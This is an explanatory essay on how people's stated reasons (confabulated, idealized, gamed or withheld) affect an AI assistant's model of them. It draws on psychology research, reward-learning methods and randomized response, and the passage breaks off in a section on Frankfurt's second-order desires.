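# How people shape the reasons they give when an AI assistant learns who they are from the answers

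## How stated reasons enter an assistant's model of a person, and the ways they can be wrong

An AI assistant that keeps a person's calendar, answers their mail or shops for them has to act on a person-model, a working picture of what that person values. The assistant can build this model from what the person does and from what they say when it asks why. A justification is the reason a person states for something they have already done. It may differ from the motivating reason, which is the consideration that led them to act.

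People who know that an assistant learns from the reasons they give have an incentive to choose those reasons carefully. An answer given today can determine which invitations the assistant declines next month, and a spouse who shares the account may read it. A person may therefore offer a reason that flatters them, one that gets the assistant to do what they want, or one that reveals little. People also misreport their reasons unintentionally, because they are wrong about them, and psychologists have argued for almost fifty years over how often that happens. A promise of confidentiality may help with someone who is hiding a reason, but it won't help someone who is mistaken about theirs.

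### What behaviour leaves open

Mara, a hypothetical user, visits her father on the last Sunday of every month but has just cancelled. Her assistant manages her calendar, which shows that her firm closes its books that week. Two explanations fit the record: work pressure kept her away (W), or she is avoiding the visits (A). If W is true, the assistant should quickly find another Sunday, and Mara will be glad of the help. If A is true, it should not, because a new date would give her another visit to get out of.

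More observation may not show whether A or W is right. As long as visits coincide with book-closing, another cancellation is about as likely under A as under W, so an assistant that started at 50/50 stays there however many it records. A cancellation in a quiet week would distinguish the two, but visits may never fall in one.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys, and teaches it by comparing pairs of recorded movements. Every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the movement that picks up the large red box. A program that has learned "prefer red" fits this record perfectly, but it favours the wrong box when the large one is blue and the small one is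 red. A single comparison conveys at most one bit of information, and here every comparison conveys the same bit. If the person had added "because it is larger", that would have shown that the preference was about size.

So the assistant asks Mara why she cancelled, and she says "work". How far should that move it? Suppose that honest people in her position answer "work" 90% of the time when W is true and 20% of the time when A is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

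- W: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- A: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Total: 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55
- Probability of W after hearing "work": 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The probability of A falls to 0.18. If Mara had given any other answer, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.40, and the probability of W would have dropped to 0.11. Either way, one question helps distinguish A from W, which no number of month-end cancellations could do.

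The update depends heavily on the 20%. If people who avoid their fathers say "work" half the time, the same answer raises W only to 0.64 (0.45 out of 0.70). If they say it 90% of the time, the answer is uninformative and W stays at 0.5. An honest person under A might say "work" because it was a lesser reason that came to mind first, or because she is sincerely mistaken about what moved her.

### Two methods that learn from reasons

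Hwang and colleagues' training method, ReCouPLe, uses a person's preference between two recorded movements and a sentence explaining it. A fixed language encoder turns the sentence into a direction in a vector space, and a second, trainable encoder turns each movement into a vector in the same space. The method splits each movement's vector into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder at right angles to it. Training pushes the part along the reason to account for the preference. The stricter of two variants also penalises any difference in the reward that the two movements get from their remainders. As a result, features the sentence doesn't mention, such as colour, become less able to explain the choice.

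In simulation this works fairly well. The researchers trained reward models on scenes where the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, then swapped the colours and counted how often the model still gave the higher reward to the movement that handled the larger cube. On the picking task, a model trained on two tasks without reasons scored 95% before the swap and 60% after it. The stricter variant of ReCouPLe scored 82% after the swap. With raw images as input, the model without reasons fell to 17%, so it was mostly relying on colour. ReCouPLe reached 71% with images, and 96% when training covered four tasks. In the version without images, the score was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, which suggests that an assistant need not ask for a reason every time.

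All of these reasons were true by construction. In the cube scenes the rationale was always that the cube is larger. In a second set of tasks, where several factors fed into the reward, Hwang and colleagues simulated a user who cites one factor per choice. For each factor *j* they computed its contribution Δ*j* to the preferred movement's advantage, and drew the reason with probability

P(cite *j*) = exp(Δ*j*) / Σ*k* exp(Δ*k*).

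The more a factor contributed, the more likely the user is to name it. The probability isn't strictly proportional to the contribution, since a factor with no influence still has some chance of being mentioned. This is still a model of an honest person, and it can produce Mara's numbers. With two factors, a user whose dread of the visit outweighs work by about 1.4 on this scale cites work 20% of the time, and a user for whom work outweighs dread by about 2.2 cites it 90% of the time. This user never picks a factor because of how it sounds. Hwang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. They assume that rationales are easily available and reliable, but grant that in practice they may be noisy or costly.

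A false reason could do more damage here than a missing one. If Mara says she cancelled because of work when the real reason was avoidance, a method of this kind would train the person-model to explain the cancellation by work and would penalise the leftover component, which contains the avoidance. It would then remove her real motive in the same way that it removes red boxes.

An earlier method takes its reasons from a language model, so it does not rely on users to explain themselves honestly. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) started with the usual preference data, pairs of responses labeled to show which is better, and prompted an off-the-shelf language model to explain why the better response had won. They then tuned a model using the standard preference loss plus a term that rewards the model for assigning high probability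 to this rationale, given the prompt and the preference. With rationales, the tuned model needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary preference tuning required. With equal data, rationales improved its win rate by 8 to 9% against the supervised fine-tuned model, which had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences.

Those gains are weak evidence that the rationales were true of anyone, because the language model was given the verdict first and then generated a plausible case for it. Such rationales can help a learner predict what people in general prefer, but for one person they are an outsider's guess. For Mara, that guess would probably be "work".

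### Four inaccurate reasons, and a test

Suppose A is true: the last few visits ended in quarrels, and Mara dreads another. Her answer to the assistant can go wrong in several ways.

Confabulation is giving a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. For example, someone might say "I had the accounts to finish" and believe it. The accounts were real, but they could have waited until Monday, and without them she would have found another reason.

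She might say, "I had a cough and didn't want to give it to him." She did have a slight cough, but she knows it had nothing to do with her decision, and she likes how the sentence makes her look. This is an idealized reason, an answer shaped to make the person giving it look better to others or to themselves.

She might say "Work, it's always like this at month's end", because she has noticed that the assistant stops proposing new dates when she blames work. If she answered honestly, the assistant might suggest that she ring her father instead. Hers is a gamed reason, because she chose it for its effect on what the assistant does later and doesn't care how it looks.

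Or she might say "It just didn't suit this week", which is true but leaves out the reason, even though she knows it. People can withhold a reason by saying nothing, being vague or giving a partial answer.

The wording of Mara's answer doesn't show which kind of reason she is giving. "Work" can be honest, confabulated or gamed, and on another day idealized, if she likes to appear indispensable. The test is whether a person would have answered differently if she had done the same thing for the same reason but believed something different about how the answer would be used or who would read it. If so, the answer was motivated. Otherwise, it was either accurate or an honest mistake. If Mara were told that her answer would not affect future scheduling, she would have no reason to give the gamed answer "work". If she were told that nobody would ever read it, she might no longer mention the cough.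 Her confabulated answers would stay the same in both cases, because she already believes them.

The test sorts answers by what they respond to, not by whether they are true. If a person has two real reasons and mentions only the more flattering one, the answer is motivated but still true as far as it goes. Someone who leaves out a reason because the question seemed to call for a short answer would say the same thing to anybody, so the omission has no motive that bears on the assistant.

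Self-deception is an awkward case for the test. Suppose Mara is avoiding her father, but admitting it hurts, and after months of not thinking about it she sincerely believes that the trouble is her work on the accounts. She would still say "work" if the answer had a different use or different readers. The test therefore classes her answer as an honest mistake, although her wish not to face the real reason plainly helped to produce it.

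One way to resolve this is to ask whether Mara's answer depends on its use at two different times, when she gives it and earlier, when the belief was forming. When she answers, nothing the assistant promises would change what she says. But if she had never expected to explain her Sundays to anyone, she might have had less need for the story in the first place. Only the moment of answering matters for designing incentives, so for that purpose the self-deceived answer belongs with confabulation. For prediction, the answer's origin matters too, because an error that grew from a wish will tend to flatter her, while an ordinary mistake could be flattering or unflattering. There are also intermediate cases. If Mara half knows the truth, she might write "I didn't want to go" in a note that deletes itself but leave it out of a log she would have to reread. Her answer then counts as motivated because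 it depends on its use, even though the reader she is worried about is herself.

### How often people are sincerely wrong

Evidence that people are sincerely wrong about their reasons has to come from settings where nobody gains by a false answer. In all the experiments below, people explain choices they have just made, so their answers are justifications in the strict sense. None of the experiments uses an AI assistant to ask the question.

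Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, chose most of their tasks so that neither vanity nor a wish for approval would lead people to credit one influence over another. In the best-known task, staged as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it.

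In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mother uses it. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had influenced them, but these reports matched the actual effect poorly. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than were probably influenced.

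Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons consult a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than looking inward, and are right when the theory happens to be right. If that were always true, asking Mara would tell the assistant no more than asking a well-informed stranger, and the machine-written rationales of Just and colleagues would be about as good as hers. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real influence is salient and plausible. But a deadline is both, so "work" would come readily to mind whether or not it was the reason, which would raise the 20%.

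The authors acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also discuss earlier experiments in which bystanders denied that the presence of others had kept them from helping someone in distress, and concede that people may be strongly motivated to deny this. Someone explaining why they cancelled on their father seems closer to those bystanders than to someone explaining a choice of stockings.

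*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection about what the stockings study tests. It argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the decision process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Nobody in the shop considered position and counted it in a pair's favour, so position caused the choice without being a motivating reason. An assistant that wants to know what Mara cares about does not need her to know about such causes. Even so, shoppers who cited the better quality of one pair were wrong, because the pairs did not differ in quality.

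In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) developed a way to detect false reasons in individuals. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected immediately in 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and the detection rate was no more than 26% even when every later sign of detection was included. In most of the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so they could not have been memories of the real choice. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

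Blind raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for swapped ones. This suggests that an assistant would struggle to spot a false reason by its hesitancy. Later researchers have repeated the effect with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

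Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many of these people had noticed the swap and kept quiet. They had 41 people judge photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each, and measured their pupil size, which grows with surprise. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers later revealed the manipulation and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they correctly identified about five in six of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they did not mention. Ten people had mentioned no swaps during the session. Nine of them explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

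These eight knew their reasons were invented, so they were not confabulating in the sense used here. They presented the reasons as their own because the situation seemed to require it, and they would presumably have said something else if they had thought the researchers wanted something different. Their answers were motivated even though the task was not a sensitive one.

Johansson considered this possibility early on. He told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment confirmed the effect was real, and that participants had not merely been afraid to say something odd was going on. Swaps were also easier to suspect in the new study, because it used a computer that might have made an error instead of a physical card trick, and it included eight swaps in thirty trials instead of three in fifteen. We therefore can't infer from the new result what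 share of the 2005 participants had noticed. But we also can't count every unchallenged swap as a sincere error, so the published rates are best read as upper limits.

Other psychologists never accepted this pessimism. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data, as *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* recounts. The best recent support comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half the people in the home studies had used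 a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the home correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

The team also tested well-informed strangers, who saw all of another person's choices and guessed the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices got no bonus, yet their reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' guesses did. So people seem to know something about their reasons that an observer cannot work out. The results surprised decision scientists; 147 of them, asked to predict the correlation for homes, guessed 0.44 on average.

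Mara's situation is less favourable than that of the participants in Morris and colleagues' study, who were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, were given a list of the attributes, and were asked about nothing embarrassing. In a student thesis on 471 people choosing food, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% named the same top factor that their choices suggested. Guessing among the nine factors would give about 11%. However, each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates.

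Asking people for their reasons can also change their preferences. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), had students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated them, and a second study found a similar shift in choices of college courses. Disagreeing with experts about jam is hardly a mistake, so reflection may not have made the preferences worse, but the shift still matters to an assistant. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to prefer an option they had rejected once an experimenter has presented it as their choice. Similarly, if Mara has said "work" a few times, she may start to plan her months as though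 it were true.

### Why incentives cannot reach a sincere error

An answer forms in two steps. Mara's motivating reason leads to a more or less accurate belief about why she acted, and that belief leads to what she says. Rewards, penalties and promises of privacy affect the second step, where they can encourage her to say what she believes. If she believes that the accounts kept her at home, a perfect incentive for truthfulness will get her to say so even if she is wrong, perhaps with more conviction than before.

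A reward might make her search harder for her reasons, but to reward accuracy rather than sincerity, the assistant would need to know the right answer already, and then it would not need to ask. Effort also does not supply missing information, as the paid observers in the study by Morris and colleagues found. And if Wilson and Schooler are right, searching harder for reasons may produce new ones.

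The assistant can allow for the error. Suppose it learns from other cases, such as people who blamed work but kept cancelling in quiet weeks, that sincere mistakes raise the 20% to 35%. It can then use 35% in the calculation, so that "work" raises W to 0.72 instead of 0.82. This correction holds as long as the error rate stays the same. The rate of sincere mistakes shouldn't change with how the assistant uses the answers, but the rate of motivated errors can. Once Mara learns that "work" stops the reminders, she will say it more often under A, and the assistant's figure will go out of date because the assistant acted on it.

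## Reasons that make the person look better: social desirability bias with an AI as the audience

When Mara blames her cough because it makes her look considerate, she shows what survey researchers call social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that one expects others to approve of. Unlike a lapse of memory, this bias pushes answers in a particular direction, which depends on who people think is listening. If Mara assumes that an AI assistant can't disapprove of her, she might leave the cough out.

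*The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of surveys on racial attitudes, treats three conditions as necessary for substantial social desirability bias: the respondent wants approval, the answer isn't private, and the respondent has a clear idea of which answer is desirable. An AI interviewer could make the answer feel private, but it doesn't reduce the wish for approval, and people have fairly clear ideas about which answers a machine prefers.

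### Looking good to others and to oneself

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus, in *Two-Component Models of Socially Desirable Responding* (1984), separated two tendencies that earlier questionnaires had mixed together. One is impression management, which means deliberately shaping an answer for an audience. The other, which he later called self-deceptive enhancement, means believing a flattering view of oneself. His questionnaire measures them with different items. People who claim that they never cover up their mistakes score on impression management, because nearly everyone has covered up a mistake and remembers it. People who claim that their first impressions of others always turn out right score on self-deceptive enhancement, because that is easy to believe.

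When Paulhus compared people who answered anonymously with people who answered in public, the public setting raised impression management more than self-deception, as one would expect. Impression management is aimed at a listener, so people have less reason to do it when they answer anonymously. Someone who believes a flattering story will tell it in either setting.

Mara's cough is impression management, so she might drop it if she were credibly promised privacy. The promise wouldn't change a flattering belief such as "I never let him down, it's only ever work", so even an assistant that offered perfect privacy would form a somewhat more flattering model of Mara than the facts support. Both are cases of image concern, the wish to appear to others or to oneself as a certain kind of person, which can affect even choices that people are paid for.

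An assistant could try to detect flattering answers instead of preventing them, as psychologists have done with lie scales, which are sets of questions designed to catch people who claim too much virtue. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) reviews research on the limits of these scales. They can reveal that people are polishing their answers, but not what the unpolished answers would have been. Job candidates with higher cognitive ability score lower on them, perhaps because they recognise what the questions are for. A high score can also reflect a real trait, such as obedience, so if Mara sounds unusually dutiful, the assistant can't conclude from that alone that she is exaggerating.

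### Taking the human interviewer away

*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) provides the best baseline because it compared people's answers with university records. The study randomly assigned recent university graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone voice or a web form, and asked about sensitive matters, including poor grades. Graduates admitted more, and reported more accurately, on the web form than to the human interviewer. The automated voice fell in between.

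The records matter because more admissions in one mode could simply mean that different people took part. Automated telephone surveys lose many respondents. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which 24% broke off with an automated voice and 2% with a human. The records let Kreuter and her colleagues separate that kind of loss from changes in what people were willing to report. University records show whether a graduate failed a course, but no equivalent record exists for reasons, such as why Mara stayed at home.

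The finding that people give franker answers to a recorded voice than to a person may not extend to AI assistants. Unlike the web form in 2008, a modern assistant converses, remembers and acts on what people tell it. There is also less evidence on assistants, and it is more mixed.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI system. Both groups used the same interface, and the students were told which interviewer they had. The interviews covered a time when the student needed academic help and got it, and a time when the student needed help and did not ask for it. Talking about the second comes close to giving a justification, because students are explaining something they failed to do, and it may be mildly embarrassing.

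The AI collected 65% more text per interview, mostly because it asked roughly 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. Individual answers were shorter with the AI (112 characters versus 150), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Raters scored the specificity of answers at 3.8 out of 5 for human-led interviews and 3.6 for AI-led ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

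The clearest difference in willingness to answer was in how often students skipped questions. Both groups had a skip button. Five of the 20 students with the AI used it, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 students with a human did (p = 0.021, without correction for the study's other comparisons). Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less socially awkward, that students may have treated the AI interview as more like a survey, or that the AI's many follow-ups may have become tedious. If refusing an AI is easier, that could help an assistant get more accurate reasons. A student who feels unable to skip a person's question has to answer, and a polite answer can easily be an idealized reason. But nobody checked whether the answers were true, and five people are too few to show which explanation is right. The AI interviewer also ran on a small model built on one from 2023,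 so the result is a poor guide to how people treat a fluent assistant they use every day.

Longer answers are not necessarily more candid. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults on immigration and tariffs. An AI that could ask up to three follow-up questions drew fuller answers than a standard survey did, but the conversation may also have changed people's opinions, as the title indicates.

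Dukanovic and Krpan studied social desirability bias directly, but compared a chatbot with a questionnaire instead of with a person. Their 159 participants were job candidates and professionals who were not applying for jobs. They matched the two groups statistically because they could not randomise who was looking for a job. Candidates have more reason to make themselves look good, so a difference between the groups' scores on a measure suggests that the measure is susceptible to the bias. The chatbot asked open questions and inferred personality scores from the answers, and they report that these scores were less susceptible than the questionnaire's.

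However, the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. Flattering answers may fail to raise scores because the measure picks up people's actual traits, or because it picks up very little about them. The result may also have more to do with hidden scoring than with whom people think they are talking to. A candidate can see that agreeing with "I am organised" on a questionnaire looks good, but it is much harder to see how a program will score a paragraph about one's week.

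The AI's manner probably matters as well. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports work by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to more conversational chatbots but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. This may be because warmth both encourages people to talk and makes them want to please the chatbot.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in an experiment with 1,800 people, later published as *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026). Their chatbot sorted open answers into categories during the conversation and asked respondents whether it had chosen correctly. People tended to agree, which slightly increased the number of wrong categories. If an assistant asks Mara "So it was work?", the easy reply is "yes", so an open question would be better.

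### Willingness and comfort are weaker evidence

Other studies ask people how they would behave with an AI, or how they felt about it. People can also shape these self-descriptions to make themselves look better.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, had 373 people imagine a mental health consultation that ends with a question about whether they ever see or hear things that others don't. Only the listener varied between versions of the script. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for a doctor in the room, 4.23 for a doctor on a chat screen and 3.85 for a chatbot. Participants also did not report feeling less inhibited with the chatbot. In earlier studies that Alsaad and colleagues summarise, by contrast, people who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing and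 less impression management.

The small gap between the chatbot and the doctor on a screen could be due to chance, and many people may not have noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale asking whether they had chatted with a machine, people assigned to the doctor on a screen averaged 5.12, close to the chatbot group's 5.92. Nobody in the study disclosed anything, so it measures an expectation, though still an informative one. People may want privacy from whoever holds the record as well as from the listener, and a chatbot plausibly makes them think of the record.

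Leybzon and colleagues report a more favourable result from an AI telephone interviewer they tested on a panel of 104 adults in the United States. A majority of those who took part in the follow-up said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human. Only 24 people answered the main follow-up, and it could reach only those who had stayed on the line for at least one question. A human interviewer conducted it, which makes it poorly suited to testing whether people are franker with machines. Three of the researchers also work for the company that built the system.

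In a larger study, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, a topic on which many people might soften their views for a stranger. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as a standard survey. The researchers had registered a question about social desirability in advance but did not analyse it, so we can't tell from this study whether people answered honestly.

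Few of these studies included "why" questions. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) included them among four kinds of follow-up question that a chatbot asked 64 people, but it had no human interviewer for comparison. Apart from the students who had not asked for help, the participants in these studies reported facts, opinions or traits, so we can only infer how they would justify their own actions to a machine.

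### Answering to someone whose views one knows

Philip Tetlock's *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983) examined how people respond when they expect to justify their views. Participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues such as capital punishment. Some believed their answers would stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them to someone they were told was liberal, someone they were told was conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know. Participants who knew the listener's politics moved their stated positions towards the listener's, while those who didn't know thought in more complex ways and more readily saw the merits of opposing positions.

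Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this line of research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They argue that people try to anticipate criticism. If people know what the listener thinks, the easiest defence is to agree. If they don't, they have to consider objections from several sides, which makes them more critical of their own reasoning. This happens only if they learn, before committing to a position, that they will have to explain themselves, and if they regard the listener as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. People who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already done.

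By the time an assistant asks Mara why she cancelled, she already has a decision to defend. The assistant could warn her in advance that it may ask about any cancellation, which might make her think harder about her reasons. But the warning could also make her cancel less often, and the assistant would then be learning from behaviour that the warning had changed.

This research used human audiences and mostly studied opinions and judgements. Applying it to an AI requires knowing whether people see the AI as a listener with unknown views. It might seem to be one, since few users know what a system rewards. If so, Mara would have no known views to agree with.

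### The AI assessment effect

People adjust their answers to what they think an AI wants. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them, which they call the AI assessment effect. The evidence is all about self-descriptions, mostly in applications for jobs, colleges or paid research, and doesn't cover the reasons people give for past actions.

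Goergen and colleagues asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college and told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They did not say what the task was, so it could not favour one approach. On a seven-point scale, people rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) when the assessor was an AI. They also thought the AI would give more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor would (5.79 against 4.19), and this belief statistically accounted for part of the shift.

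A second experiment found the effect again in a sample of 1,166 people that matched the United States population on age, gender and ethnicity. The effect did not depend detectably on how much people knew about AI or how often they used it. Age was the only measured trait that made a statistically significant difference, with the effect fading among people over about 62.

Another of the twelve studies included people whom nobody was assessing. Their average analytical self-rating was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. The increase over the unassessed group was more than twice as large with an AI assessor as with a human one. The researchers treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth. Those answers are probably closer to it, but they would still include self-deceptive enhancement, because people who believe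 something flattering about themselves would report it even without an assessor.

The same participants described themselves again at least four days later, some for a different kind of assessor. Their answers changed more when the assessor changed. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. The cut-off was an example, but others gave similar patterns. Some of the 27% would presumably have crossed it even with the same assessor, because people rarely rate themselves identically twice.

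The effect remained, but was small, when the answers had real consequences. In a study of 1,789 online workers, entry to a research pool depended on how they ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, as descriptions of themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26, where 18 means no preference and a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The median was 18 for people who expected a human to judge the ranking and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. A field test with freelancers applying for an event-planning job found an effect in the same direction, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

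If beliefs about AI cause the shift, changing the beliefs should change the answers. The researchers tested this twice with the ranking task. In one experiment, they asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants then ranked themselves as people facing a human did, with a median of 20, compared with 18 for those who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants that it was a misjudgement to think an algorithm ignores emotion and intuition, and asked them for a reason why it might take them into account. The effect reversed, with the median rising to 21, compared with 20 for a human assessor and 19 for the algorithm without the message.

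Many people dropped out of both experiments when they reached the writing task, which weakens the results. In the first, 196 people left the group that had to write, and fewer than 30 left each of the others. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious, or more willing to go along with the researchers. But greater conscientiousness alone doesn't obviously explain a shift towards intuition, so the belief remains the most plausible cause.

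Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, put the finding more dramatically in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see." The measured shifts are a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale, or a place or two in a ranking. They still matter to an assistant that treats every answer as evidence, because they all go in the same direction and so don't average out.

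Taken with the older survey results, this suggests that people may still try to look good to an AI, but in a different way. Mara may stop mentioning her cough, since she doesn't expect software to be moved by her consideration for her father. She may say "work" instead, because it seems like the kind of practical reason that software respects, unlike "I dread the quarrel." Suppose this raises the share of people avoiding a visit who say "work" from 20% to 30%. The answer then raises the probability of work pressure from 0.5 to 0.75, instead of to 0.82.

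In an exploratory result, people facing an AI assessor also played down their creativity and the weight they give to ethical and social considerations. An assistant needs information about those considerations to learn what someone values. If people leave them out because they think a machine has no use for them, the assistant's model will represent its users as more calculating than they are.

The assistant could try to correct the belief by telling Mara that feelings count too, but the reversal shows that any description of what the assistant is interested in also tells people what a good answer would look like. If 30% of the people who really were kept away by work now gave a more emotional reason, instead of 10%, the assistant would put the probability of work at 0.11 after hearing such a reason, when it was actually 0.27. Asking people to question their own expectations, without naming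 a better answer, is safer because it brought them level with the human-assessor group and no further.

The effect also persists when a human is added as a reader. In a further experiment, Goergen and colleagues told some people that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision. Their median ranking was 19, halfway between 18 for the AI alone and 20 for the human alone. People seem to write for everyone they think will read the answer. Mara, who shares her account with her husband, may give a reason that sounds practical enough for the assistant and kind enough for him.

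### Privacy by chance, and what it costs

Stanley Warner showed in *Randomized Response* (1965) how an interviewer can build privacy into a question instead of promising it. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability *p* it lands on "I belong to group A", and otherwise on "I do not belong to group A". The respondent says only whether the statement it landed on is true. A "yes" is safe to give because only the respondent knows which statement it confirms.

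The interviewer can still work out how common A is. If a share π of people belong to A and everyone follows the rules, the share who say "yes" is

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*),

which rearranges to

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 0.7 and 42% saying "yes", π = 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30. The randomness adds noise, so in this example Warner's method needs about seven times as many respondents as a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. That is acceptable in a large survey if people would have lied when asked directly.

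An assistant that wants to know about Mara has a sample of one. Let the statement be "I was avoiding the visit", and let the assistant start at 50%. If she was avoiding it, she says "yes" with probability 0.7, and if she wasn't, with probability 0.3. After a "yes", Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

A "no" lowers the probability to 0.30. It conveys about 0.12 of a bit of information, compared with one full bit for a truthful answer to the direct question, which would have settled the matter.

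Changing *p* can't fix this, because Mara's privacy depends on her answer being weak evidence. She can say "yes" safely because anyone who sees the answer, including her husband and the assistant, can only move from 50% to 70%. Setting *p* to 0.9 would let the assistant reach 90%, but her husband would reach 90% too. Repeating the question causes the same problem. After three "yes" answers with a fresh spin each time, the probability is 93% and Mara has very little privacy left.

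The method could still help indirectly. To estimate how often people make their reasons sound better, a developer could use a randomized question to ask thousands of willing users whether the last reason they gave their assistant was the real one. Mara's assistant could then replace the 20% with a realistic figure without learning anything about her. The estimate would miss everyone who believes their own flattering reason, because they would sincerely report that it was the real one.

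## When an idealized reason is an aspiration and not a distortion

When Mara blames work for missing a visit to her father, her assistant can give that answer less weight because she may be avoiding him. But her answer also implies that she would have visited if she could. Even if that wasn't true that Sunday, it may describe the daughter she wants to be. If so, discounting the answer discards useful information about her.

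The argument for discounting has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The person-model should capture what moves the person.
2. An idealized reason misreports what moved the person.
3. So the assistant should correct for idealized reasons before it learns from them.

The second premise is mostly sound. If Mara stayed away because she dreaded a quarrel, "work" is the wrong explanation for the cancellation, even if the wish behind that answer was decent. The first premise is more doubtful. Knowing what motivates people helps an assistant predict what they will do, but its job is to act for them, and people sometimes want help acting differently than they usually do.

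### Wanting to be moved by something else

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. Mara's wish to stay at home is a first-order desire. If she also wishes she didn't want to, that is a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in a stronger kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines this as wanting something to be your will, meaning the desire that actually produces your action.

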